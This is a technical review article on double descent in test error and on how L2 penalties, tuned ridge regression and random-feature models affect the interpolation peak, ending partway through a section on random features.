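# Regularisation and double descent: whether data augmentation, L1 and L2 penalties, batch normalisation and dropout remove the peak in test error

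## What the double-descent curve is and what regularisers do

In double descent, a trained model's test error (its error on new data) falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Classical statistics predicts only the first part of this curve, a U with the best model size at the bottom and overfitting to the right. Practitioners have long used regularisers to reduce overfitting. A regulariser is anything in training that favours some solutions over others. Regularisers differ in how they change the double-descent curve, and the cause of the peak explains why.

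### The curve and its three axes

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018; journal version 2019). Their clearest example used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a random-feature model, a network whose first layer consists of fixed random functions, so only the last layer's weights are trained. As they added features, test error followed the familiar U, then peaked at 10,000 features, one per image, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, peaked near 40,000 parameters because it had to fit ten numbers per image, one for each class. Random forests gave a similar curve.

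*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the double-descent curve back three decades, at least to the work of Manfred Opper, and points out that linear models show it as well as neural networks. Belkin and colleagues offered several reasons why so few people had noticed it. Statisticians mostly worked with small, fixed sets of features, and when they used richer models they almost always regularised them, "attenuating or masking the interpolation peak". Much of the later confusion about regularisers comes from failing to distinguish shrinking the peak from hiding it.

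Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the curve in modern networks, namely image classifiers of varying width and Transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained to translate. They also found it when they varied training time or the number of training samples instead of model size. The test error of a large image classifier trained on partly wrong labels fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again with further training. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger model, so adding data moves the peak towards larger models, and a model that was past the peak can end up at it. For some of their Transformers, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made the test loss worse.

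To put the three axes on one scale, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity, the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches, on average, close to zero training error. They hypothesised that raising effective complexity should lower test error when it is well below or well above the number of training samples, but may lower or raise test error in the critical zone where the two are about equal. The hypothesis is informal, since they set "close to zero" at 0.1 by rule of thumb and could not say how wide the critical zone is. Because the definition covers the whole training procedure, including its length and any regulariser, a regulariser could shift the critical zone without changing the number of parameters.

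*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) criticises the use of parameter count as the horizontal axis. It argues that in the original experiments, adding parameters first increased the model's capacity and then improved its features at fixed capacity, and that plotting these two effects separately gives an ordinary curve for each. This changes how the horizontal axis is labelled, but the error at the threshold is still high.

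### Why the error peaks: the case of least squares

The peak can be very large even in a small example without noise. *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) samples the smooth function tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of increasing degree by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors at those points. The fit improves at first, then begins to swing between the sample points near the ends of the interval. At degree 50, where the polynomial first passes through every point, the largest error exceeds ten million. This error falls again from degree 50 to 58. Rounding errors do not contribute to the peak.

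The mechanism is easiest to follow in linear regression. The training inputs form a matrix with one row for each sample and one column for each parameter. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. Least squares finds the model's weight along a direction by dividing the part of the training labels that belongs to that direction by s. This also divides the noise in the labels by s, so an error of size e in the labels becomes an error of size e/s in the weight, and its contribution to the squared test error grows as 1/s². Noise of variance 1 contributes 0.01 when s = 10 and 10,000 when s = 0.01.

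In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) express the error added along each direction as the product of three factors: 1/s, how far the test input points along that direction, and the size of the label error there. The peak appears only when all three are large. On three public datasets (life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes), plain linear regression produced a sharp spike in test error at the threshold, and removing any one factor eliminated it.

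The smallest singular value comes close to zero when samples and parameters are equal in number because one direction in the data then has a very weak signal. With 1,000 parameters, for example, 999 random samples cover every direction but one. The thousandth sample must supply all the information about the remaining direction, but on average only a thousandth of its squared length points that way. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) works through an idealised case in which all the singular values equal the number of dimensions, d, until adding one random sample reduces the smallest to about one. When samples far outnumber parameters, many samples inform every direction, and when they are far fewer, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each direction they span has a strong signal.

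*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) proves how adding parameters affects s, the smallest singular value of the data matrix. An extra column never raises s below the threshold, and never lowers it from the threshold on. So if 1/s has a maximum, it lies where parameters equal samples. The theorem does not guarantee that the maximum is large. McKelvey also describes a model whose columns are perpendicular and equally long up to the threshold, so that its singular values are all equal. Reaching an exact fit is harmless in that model, because the harm comes from a badly conditioned matrix, one with a large ratio between its largest and smallest non-zero singular values. This ratio, the condition number, also governs how slowly gradient descent (the step-by-step method that trains most models) converges, which is one reason explanations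 of the peak in terms of noise and in terms of optimisation are easy to mix up.

Past the threshold there are infinitely many exact fits, and the error depends on which one training selects. Lafon and Thomas prove in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2021) that, for least squares, gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights never gain a component in a direction absent from the training data. At the threshold there is only one exact fit, and it needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. Adding parameters creates more ways to fit the same labels, and the smallest norm among them falls. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points, the norm of the weights fell from about 695 on their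 scale with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

### Bias, variance and label noise

Statisticians divide expected squared error into bias, variance and error that no model can avoid. Bias is the error of the average fit over many possible training sets. Variance is the scatter of the individual fits around that average. Nakkiran's note on linear regression gives approximate formulas for both on either side of the threshold. The figures below are calculated from those formulas for a model with 1,000 parameters, true weights of length 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they leave out the unavoidable error.

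| Training samples | Error from directions the samples miss | Error from label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Here the axis is sample size, so the region with more parameters than samples is at the top. At 990 samples the regression does no better than a model that always answers zero, which would also score 1.00, although it did well at 900. The column for missed directions combines the bias with some variance that depends on which samples were drawn, and it falls steadily. The peak comes entirely from the noise column. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent in general largely to variance, which rises sharply near the threshold and shrinks again beyond it.

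If variance causes the peak, averaging many separately trained models should flatten it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested this on small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a fifth of the labels replaced at random. Single networks showed the peak, but an average over eight runs of a noisy form of gradient descent, which samples many plausible settings of the weights instead of settling on one, showed no pronounced peak. When all the labels were random, single networks of one width near the threshold had a test loss of 8.66, while the average had a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten classes. The averaged runs also included a preference for small weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.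 Without that preference, at 20% label noise, Cheng and Spiegel had to average at least 32 ordinary networks to stop the error rising between two widths near the threshold. Linear and random-feature models have exact theories, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) acknowledges that deep networks still lack a complete one.

Label noise raises the peak because it supplies the errors that small singular values amplify. Researchers often add it on purpose by giving a fixed share of training examples a random wrong label. In the experiments of Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, one family of networks had only a plateau at the threshold on clean CIFAR-10 labels, which grew into a peak as label noise was added. The peak also moved to larger models, since random labels are harder to fit. A peak can also appear without added noise. The same family peaked on CIFAR-100,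 a version with a hundred classes, with no noise added, and Trefethen's polynomials have none at all. Anything in the target that the best model of a given kind cannot capture has the same effect as noise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if the random wrong labels were replaced with labels from a deterministic scrambling rule too complicated for the network to represent, a perfect predictor would make no mistakes, but the network would face the same task as before and show the same peak.

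The random starting values of a network's weights are a further source of variance. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, separated their effect from that of label noise by varying sample size and model size independently. With very noisy labels they found two peaks. The peak where samples equal input dimensions comes from label noise alone, and an explicit penalty hardly affects it because the network's nonlinearity already damps it. The peak where samples equal parameters also depends on the random starting values and appears even without noise, and regularisation can suppress it. An apparently single peak in a noisy experiment may therefore be two peaks that respond differently to the same regulariser.

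### The regularisers

Regularisers can be explicit, meaning added on purpose, or implicit in the optimiser or the model. For example, gradient descent tends towards small weights, and without this implicit regularisation there would be little reason to expect a second descent in linear regression.

The L2 penalty adds to the training loss a term proportional to the sum of squared weights, with strength λ. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and in neural networks it is usually called weight decay. In least squares it replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which stays bounded however small s becomes. As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm, or ridgeless, solution. The L1 penalty uses the sum of absolute weights instead and sets many weights to exactly zero, so the fitted model is smaller than its parameter count suggests. Early stopping ends training when the error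 on held-out data stops improving. Gradient descent fits the directions with small singular values last, so stopping early leaves those directions, which amplify noise the most, largely unfitted.

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, so that the fit cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, with their original labels. Adding random noise to the inputs is a similar technique. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread within each small batch of examples. Its main purpose is to make training faster and more stable, and any regularising effect is a by-product.

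### Removed, moved or not reached

Whether a regulariser removes the rise in test error is a separate question from whether larger models still do better. In the digit experiments of Belkin and colleagues, the peak was enormous, yet the largest models were still the best. A regulariser can also flatten the curve so much that extra size brings no improvement. A monotone curve, one that never rises, means only that a larger model is no worse. Even when there is a second descent, the error can remain high. Trefethen's polynomials become less erratic past degree 50 but never fit the function closely.

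Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues report peaks in test error in networks trained with data augmentation and in others trained with weight decay. OpenAI's summary of their paper, *Deep double descent*, is therefore too simple when it describes the phenomenon as appearing "when not using early stopping or regularization".

The peak is removed if test error does not rise at any size. The proven example is ridge regression with λ tuned optimally for each model or sample size, under conditions that *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) sets out. The peak is moved if the rise happens at a different size. For example, augmentation can make the training set harder to fit, so that only a larger network reaches the threshold. The peak is not reached if no rise appears because training stops short of an exact fit. Early stopping usually works this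 way, and the same network would often go over the peak if training continued.

Readers often cannot distinguish these cases from a plot of test error alone. A peak that has moved may lie beyond the largest model trained, and Belkin and colleagues warn that the peak can be narrow enough to fall between two of the sizes tested. Training error helps, because a network that still makes many mistakes on its training data has not reached the threshold. This matters for large-scale language and vision training, where the peak generally does not appear, as Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*.

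The L2 penalty could be placed under two of the outcomes. With any positive λ, a model of any size never fits noisy labels exactly, so one could say that it never reaches the threshold. The penalty still counts as removing the peak if training runs to the minimum of the penalised loss and the curve has no rise, because further training would not bring the peak back. Whether the rise disappears depends on the strength of the penalty. Belkin and colleagues added an L2 penalty of four millionths to one of their random-feature experiments to keep the computation stable near the threshold, and the peak was still there.

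## The L2 penalty in linear regression

Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty is the best-understood case in which a regulariser removes the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, the expected test error of this method never rises as samples or parameters increase. Their theorems hold at every finite size, whereas most earlier theory described the limit of infinitely large models and datasets.

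The theorems rely on strict assumptions. Each input consists of d independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. The label is a weighted sum of these variables, with true weights β, plus normal noise of variance σ². The theorems concern the expected test error of ridge regression, which is the average over random training sets of n such samples.

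### The best penalty

For isotropic inputs, test error is σ² plus the squared distance between the fitted and the true weights. That distance splits into one term for each direction in the data matrix. Write s₁ to s_d for the singular values, counting a zero for every direction that the samples do not cover. The expected test error is then the average, over training sets, of

σ² + Σᵢ (λ²‖β‖²/d + σ²sᵢ²) / (sᵢ² + λ)²

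where ‖β‖ is the length of the true weight vector. The part with λ² is bias, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and loses some of the truth. The other part of the sum comes from label noise. Isotropic data have no preferred direction, so on average each direction carries an equal share, ‖β‖²/d, of the truth's squared length.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best penalty:

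λ = dσ²/‖β‖²

This formula doesn't depend on the singular values, so the same penalty is best at every sample size. The best penalty increases with label noise and decreases with the size of the true weights. At this penalty, the bias and noise terms in each direction sum to σ²/(sᵢ² + λ), which is that direction's contribution to the test error.

One of the paper's simulations has d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, which makes the best penalty 500 × 0.25 = 125. With 500 samples, the smallest singular value is around 1/√500, and its square is about 0.002. Without a penalty, the corresponding direction adds about 0.25/0.002 = 125 to the test error, compared with an unavoidable error of 0.25. With the best penalty, it adds 0.25/125.002, or about 0.002. A direction that the samples do not cover at all also adds 0.002, because its weight stays at zero and the fit misses a five-hundredth of ‖β‖². So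 under the best penalty, no direction adds more error than leaving it out would, and all 500 together add at most 1.

The table extends the example to other sample sizes and penalties. It gives the expected test error above the unavoidable 0.25. The unpenalised figures come from the exact formula for Gaussian inputs, using the minimum-norm solution when there are fewer than 500 samples. The penalised figures come from a large-sample approximation in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024).

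| Samples | No penalty | λ = 1.25 | λ = 125 (best) | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 450 | 2.40 | 1.68 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 500 | infinite | 2.40 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 550 | 2.55 | 1.71 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 750 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The entry for 500 samples without a penalty is infinite because a few training sets have singular values so close to zero that their errors dominate the average. A penalty a hundred times too weak makes the peak finite but doesn't remove it. A curve that falls throughout is poor evidence that the penalty is a good one, because a penalty eight times too strong also produces such a curve, and its error at 1,000 samples is higher than with no penalty.

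### Why another sample cannot hurt

The proof compares a training set with the same set plus one more sample. By the Cauchy interlacing theorem, adding a row to a matrix never lowers any of its singular values, if zero singular values are counted too. Under the best penalty, each direction's contribution, σ²/(s² + λ), falls as its singular value s rises. Every term in the sum therefore falls or stays the same, and so does the average over training sets.

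Without a penalty, the argument fails below the threshold, where each new sample turns a zero singular value into a positive one that may be very small. In the example, this can raise the error along a direction from 0.002 to 125. The unpenalised fit does better along that direction than a weight of zero only when s² exceeds 125.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the error does not rise with more data for any fixed vector of true weights β. The weaker claim, that the error does not rise when averaged over many possible β, is close to obvious. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) recalls that if the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with equal variances, suitably tuned ridge regression is the best possible predictor under squared error. More data cannot make such a predictor worse on average, because one can always ignore the extra sample.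 With isotropic inputs the two claims differ little, since all true weight vectors of the same length have the same expected error. When some inputs vary more than others, the error also depends on the direction of β, and the remaining open questions concern this case.

### Penalties other than the best one

The best penalty depends on the noise level and the size of the true weights, and an analyst seldom knows either, but the choice can be rough. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that any fixed penalty above the best value gives a test error curve that is monotone in the number of samples, and their proof works from half the best value upward. In the example, any penalty of at least 62.5 gives a monotone curve. Below that, a weakly covered direction can add more to the test error than an uncovered one, so the term-by-term argument no longer applies, although the curve may still be monotone.

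Analysts usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, instead compute it iteratively from estimates of the noise and the true weights. They prove that the procedure converges when noise is limited. On synthetic data, its test error was close to the lowest achievable over a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels. The procedure requires one or two extra ridge fits beforehand.

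How λ scales with the amount of data matters more than its exact value. Nakkiran and colleagues add up the squared errors, so the best penalty in the example stays at 125 as the number of samples grows. Patil and colleagues average the squared errors, as many formulations do, so the best penalty becomes 125/n. Keeping this per-sample penalty fixed in effect applies a weaker total penalty to smaller datasets, where it may fall well short of 125.

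Patil and colleagues prove that for any fixed per-sample penalty, even with isotropic inputs, there is a noise level at which more data increases test error over some range of sample sizes. In their formulas, variance is highest when the ratio of parameters to samples is 1 + λ, so with λ = 1 it peaks at two parameters per sample instead of one. (The theorem as printed swaps the labels for bias and variance.) A fixed per-sample penalty also lowers this peak, and whether total error still rises depends on how noisy the labels are.

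### Larger models

To study model size, Nakkiran and colleagues project p-dimensional inputs onto a random d-dimensional subspace before fitting. Increasing d makes the model larger without changing the task. They prove that when the penalty is tuned at each size, a model with d + 1 parameters has expected test error no higher than a model with d. This holds for any number of samples, any noise level and any true weights.

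The part of the true weights outside the subspace acts like extra label noise. If the true weights have squared length 1, each new dimension reduces the squared length of this unmodelled part by 1/p. With the best penalty, estimating the weight along the new dimension adds at most 1/p to the error, so adding a parameter doesn't increase the total error. The penalty needs retuning as the model grows because the effective noise falls.

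The theorem depends on random projection, which makes every added dimension equally informative on average. Beyond linear regression, the paper has experiments but no proofs. For example, the test error curve was largely monotone for convolutional networks with weight decay tuned at each width.

### A counterexample in two dimensions

Tuned ridge regression is not monotone for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a distribution in which every input lies along one of two axes. The label is always 1 along the first axis. Along the second, the label is +A or −A at random, so the best weight there is zero.

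Suppose first that both axes are equally likely, A is 10, and the analyst may choose λ after seeing the inputs. With one sample, the best choice is no penalty if the sample lies on the clean axis and an infinite penalty if it lies on the noisy one. Two samples have an even chance of lying on different axes. If they do, the same λ applies to both axes, and any penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also worsens the estimate on the clean axis.

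In the actual counterexample, the analyst must choose λ knowing only the number of samples, as in the theorems. The noisy axis now has probability 0.02 and A is 20. With one sample, the best penalty is about 0.17 and the expected test error is below 8.157. With two samples, the best penalty is about 0.64 and the expected test error is above 8.179. In both cases 8 of the error is unavoidable, and the second sample raises the rest by about a seventh.

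This distribution violates two assumptions of the theorem, since the inputs are not Gaussian and the noise is much larger for some inputs than for others. Test error rises because a second sample nearly doubles the chance of drawing an input on the noisy axis, while ridge regression applies the same penalty strength to both axes. This differs from the usual peak, where small singular values amplify the noise, because every non-zero singular value here is at least 1.

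### Unequal variances and the open conjecture

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, so the test error of unpenalised regression can have more than one peak. In a 30-dimensional simulation, Nakkiran and colleagues gave fifteen inputs variance 10 and the other fifteen variance 1, and placed almost all of the true weight on one low-variance input. Test error without a penalty peaked near 15 samples and again at 30. Fifteen samples are just enough to fit the high-variance inputs, and the influence of the low-variance ones acts largely as noise. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) describes earlier, more general theory in which well-separated scales of variance produce one peak each.

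Tuning λ at each sample size removed both peaks in the simulation, which averaged 5,000 trials. Unlike in the isotropic case, the best λ changed with the number of samples. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the test error of tuned ridge regression never rises as samples are added, for Gaussian inputs with any covariance (how much the inputs vary and how they vary together). They could not prove this, but reduced it to a statement about random matrices. Roughly, an extra sample must reduce the bias by enough that a stronger penalty can offset any added variance without cancelling the reduction in bias. They checked the statement numerically in a variety of cases.

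Wu and Xu (2020) gave a partial proof the same year in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*. They showed that, in the limit where samples and parameters grow in proportion, the tuned curve is monotone for general covariances if the true weights are random with no preferred direction. The best penalty then has a simple formula, which makes the curve tractable, but it usually has no such formula when the true weights are fixed.

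Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, avoided this obstacle and settled the conjecture in the same limit. They studied a different procedure, which fits the minimum-norm solution to each of many random subsamples of the data and averages the fits. They proved that the averaged fit has the same limiting error as a single ridge fit to all the data, with smaller subsamples corresponding to stronger penalties. The best subsample size therefore gives the same error as the best penalty. The effect of more data is much easier to establish for the averaged fit, because its error at any given subsample size does not rise when the full dataset grows. The error at the best subsample size therefore does not rise either, and the same is true of tuned ridge regression.

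The theorem of Patil and Du is broader than the conjecture in one respect, because the labels may depend on the inputs in any way, linear or not, subject to mild limits on extreme values. It requires the signal and noise levels to stay fixed as the ratio of parameters to samples changes. It also requires the inputs to be linear mixtures of independent variables, which excludes the two-axis counterexample. Its main limitation is that it covers only infinitely large problems, so it rules out a lasting peak but not small rises at particular finite sizes. The original conjecture, which concerns every finite size, appears to be still open.

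In 2024 Patil and colleagues extended the limiting result to test data that differ from the training data, provided that λ is optimal for the test data. In their example, which used handwritten digits with five degrees of mismatch between training and test sets, the error of tuned ridge regression fell steadily as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem for random-feature models in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. When the penalty is tuned, the test error of these models falls as the number of features or samples grows.

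### When the best penalty is negative

Beyond the threshold, where there are more parameters than samples, the best λ can be zero or even negative. A negative penalty rewards large weights, within a bound that keeps the solution well defined. It can help because the minimum-norm solution already shrinks the weights, sometimes by more than the task requires. Wu and Xu showed that, when there is little noise, the best λ in this regime is negative if the true weights are largest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If they are largest along the directions of least variation, the best λ is positive even without noise. With fewer parameters than samples, it is never negative.

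A mismatch between training and test data can also make the best penalty negative. When Patil and colleagues removed the digits 2, 3 and 4 from the test set but not from the training set, the best penalty dropped from 1.03 to −0.48. They also proved that the tuned curve stays monotone when negative penalties are allowed. They found that allowing them lowers the error considerably in some overparameterised problems, but most software searches only positive values.

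The penalty that removes the peak at the threshold may harm a much larger model trained on the same data. With isotropic inputs, a single λ works at every sample size, but this no longer holds when the input variances differ.

### Weighting the penalty

An ordinary L2 penalty penalises all weights equally. When the inputs have unequal variances, an analyst can penalise some directions more than others, and one such choice gives a monotone curve without relying on the conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction makes the data isotropic, so the original theorem applies at every finite size. In the original units, this means weighting the penalty by the covariance of the inputs. (The paper's main text has the inverse covariance, but its own change of variables gives the covariance itself.) Estimating the covariance requires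 only inputs, so unlabelled data can help remove the peak.

This weighting penalises high-variance directions most. It would suit the 30-dimensional simulation, where nearly all of the true weight was on a low-variance input. If the true weight is on high-variance inputs instead, the penalty suppresses the weights that matter.

Wu and Xu compared weighting matrices that share their axes with the covariance of the inputs. As λ goes to zero, weighting by that covariance gives the lowest variance, while weighting by the inverse of the signal covariance gives the lowest bias. The signal covariance describes how large the true weights tend to be in each direction, so its inverse puts a lighter penalty on weights that are likely to be large. Once λ is tuned, this inverse weighting gives the lowest error at any noise level, so the weighting with the finite-size guarantee does not in general have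 the lowest error.

Analysts rarely know the signal covariance, so Wu and Xu suggest trying different powers of the input covariance and choosing among them on held-out data. In their simulations, some of these beat the ordinary penalty. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* gives exact conditions, for very large problems, under which ridge regression with the ordinary penalty is the best of all continuous rules for shrinking directions according to their singular values. It remains the best under unequal variances if each level of variance has a share of the signal proportional to its number of directions.

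### An application: maps from a few sensors

In some engineering problems, the signal covariance is available from past records. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from a small number of sensors. They had 1,727 weekly maps, each with 44,219 ocean points, and kept a fifth of the maps for testing. From the rest they extracted 100 modes, which are spatial patterns that account for most of the variation. Reconstructing a map means estimating the strength of each mode from the sensor readings, so the modes are the parameters and the sensors are the samples.

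Klishin and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of sensor placement, measurement noise, map content and estimation method. With least squares, the error spiked when the number of sensors was close to 100 or, in some arrangements, with fewer sensors. The spike appeared only when there was measurement noise or variation outside the 100 modes. When they removed both, 100 sensors were enough for a perfect reconstruction.

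A ridge-type estimator suppressed the spike completely. Its penalty on each mode is inversely proportional to how much that mode varied in the training maps, the weighting that Wu and Xu found to be best. The expected measurement noise sets the penalty's overall strength. This result matters in practice because engineers commonly use as many sensors as modes, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice. In a second case, a simplified simulation of a differential equation, they reduced error with less computation by combining the regularised estimator with fewer sensors than modes.

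## Random features: what Mei and Montanari showed in 2019

An ordinary linear regression model gains a parameter only by gaining an input, but a neural network can grow while its inputs stay the same. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) derived an exact formula for the test error of a simple network that grows in this way. The formula reproduces the whole double-descent curve, including a second descent that ends below the first. Tuning an L2 penalty for each network size removes the peak.

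The claim that data augmentation, L1 and L2 penalties, batch normalisation and dropout work by smoothing the optimisation landscape has been credited to "Mei et al. 2019". This paper first circulated in 2019 and is the most likely source, but its results are about something else.

### The model

The network is a two-layer random-feature model, the type that Belkin and colleagues used for their digit experiment. Each input x is a random point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each of the N units in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with its own fixed random weights θ, and passes it through an activation function σ, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the second-layer weights a, one for each of these features, by minimising

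(1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢ σ(θᵢ·xⱼ/√d))² + (Nλ/d) Σᵢ aᵢ²

over n samples with labels y. This is ridge regression with random features in place of the raw inputs.

Mei and Montanari let N, n and d grow to infinity with the ratios N/d and n/d fixed. In this limit the test error no longer depends on which random features and data are drawn. To calculate it, they expressed the error in terms of a single matrix with N + n rows, built from the features and the data, and worked out how one row and column relate to the others. This gives a pair of equations that are easy to solve numerically. In simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 samples, averages over 20 runs lay very close to the predicted curves.

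The formula has the form

S·B + (τ² + Q)·V + Q

where S is the strength of the linear part of the target function, Q the strength of its nonlinear part, and τ² the variance of the label noise. B and V are the bias and variance terms, which depend on the two ratios, on λ and on the activation function. The unavoidable noise in new labels is left out.

Q appears twice because the network learns none of the nonlinear part, which remains as error and also disturbs the fit as label noise does. Mei and Montanari illustrated this with three targets that had the same linear part. One had label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two had no noise but a quadratic term of the same strength. The three test-error curves were almost identical. This inability to learn the nonlinear part severely limits the model as a stand-in for real networks. To learn even a quadratic function, a random-feature network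 needs N to grow about as fast as d².

### A peak without label noise

The paper's opening example has a linear target of strength 1, no label noise, and three samples per input dimension. It compares λ = 10⁻⁸, which stands in for no penalty, with λ = 10⁻³. The table gives test errors calculated from the formula for both penalties and for the best λ at each network size. A network that always outputs zero would have a test error of 1.

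| Features per sample (N/n) | λ = 10⁻⁸ | λ = 10⁻³ | Best λ at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 1 | about 150 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Very large | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

With almost no penalty, the test error peaks where the number of features equals the number of samples. Raising the penalty λ to 10⁻³ cuts the peak from about 150 to 0.63 and moves it to slightly smaller networks. The error still falls to 0.59, at about 0.57 features per sample, before rising to 0.63, but this bump is shallow enough to miss easily on a plot.

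Since this example has no label noise, Mei and Montanari attribute the whole error to bias. They prove that both bias and variance become infinite at N = n as λ goes to zero, whereas in linear regression with random inputs only the variance does.

This difference is partly a matter of definition. Mei and Montanari average the fits over label noise alone, holding the training inputs and first-layer weights fixed. Under the more common definition, variation in the fits across training sets also counts as variance, so some of what they call bias would be variance. Their result agrees with d'Ascoli and colleagues' finding that the random starting weights contribute to this peak even when the labels are noise-free.

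Another theorem in the paper helps explain where the disturbance comes from. In the limit, the test error stays the same if each feature is replaced by the sum of a constant, a multiple of the weighted sum of the inputs, and independent random noise. The nonlinear part of the activation function therefore acts as noise in the features. A limited number of noisy features cannot reproduce even a linear target exactly. With three features per input dimension, the formula gives a shortfall of about 14% of the target's variance, however much data is available. At the threshold, small singular values amplify this shortfall just as they would amplify label errors.

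### Why the largest networks do best

Mei and Montanari prove that, when the penalty is vanishingly small, both bias and variance fall steadily as the network grows past the threshold. The proof covers any activation function that meets mild conditions. In linear regression with isotropic inputs, bias rises past the threshold, so the lowest error comes with fewer parameters than samples unless the theorist assumes that small models lack relevant inputs. The random-feature model has its lowest error past the threshold without this assumption, because extra features average out the noise in the existing ones even though they add no new inputs. In the table, the test error of an unpenalised network is 0.62 at best below the threshold and 0.028 when the network is very large.

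In the paper's plots, very large networks have the lowest error at every fixed positive λ shown, but a large unpenalised network is not always a good choice. With three samples per dimension, as before, and label noise with five times the variance of the target, the formula gives a very large unpenalised network an error of 1.64, which is worse than always answering zero. The error still falls a second time as the network grows, but it ends higher than where the curve began. The best penalty reduces the very large network's error to 0.65.

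These results describe a penalty that goes to zero after the network and the data have become infinitely large. Mei and Montanari conjectured but did not prove that the minimum-norm solution, which has no penalty at all, gives the same error.

### Tuning the penalty removes the peak

Mei and Montanari plotted the test error against network size for a range of penalties λ, with ten samples per dimension. The signal was five times as strong as the noise in one plot and a fifth as strong in the other. The peak at N = n became less prominent as λ increased. When they chose the best λ for each network size, the error kept falling as the network grew.

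The last column of the table shows the same outcome without noise. In that example, the best λ falls as the network grows, from about 0.05 at half a feature per sample to 0.025 at the threshold and 0.01 at two features per sample. At ten features per sample, the best λ is zero. A single λ therefore can't be best at every size, as was also true in linear regression with unequal variances.

Mei and Montanari proved a formula for the test error at any given λ. They then computed curves from the formula and saw that the peak disappears when the penalty is tuned, which is slightly weaker evidence than a theorem about tuned penalties. Simon, Karkada and colleagues later proved such a theorem.

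Mei and Montanari also offer an intuition for why the penalty works. At λ = 10⁻³, the training error fell steadily as N grew and was close to zero beyond N = n. The penalty term, which measures the size of the second-layer weights, rose until N = n and then fell. If the size of the weights is a better measure of complexity than the number of features, the model becomes simpler beyond the threshold. A well-chosen penalty should keep the weights small near the threshold, where they would otherwise be largest. Mei and Montanari expect the same pattern in other models.

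### When the best penalty is zero

Linear regression with noisy labels and isotropic inputs always benefits from some penalty, but a very large random-feature network may not. Mei and Montanari found that the best penalty λ for such a network is zero when the signal-to-noise ratio, ρ, is above a critical value. They define ρ as the strength of the linear part of the target divided by the combined strength of the label noise and the nonlinear part.

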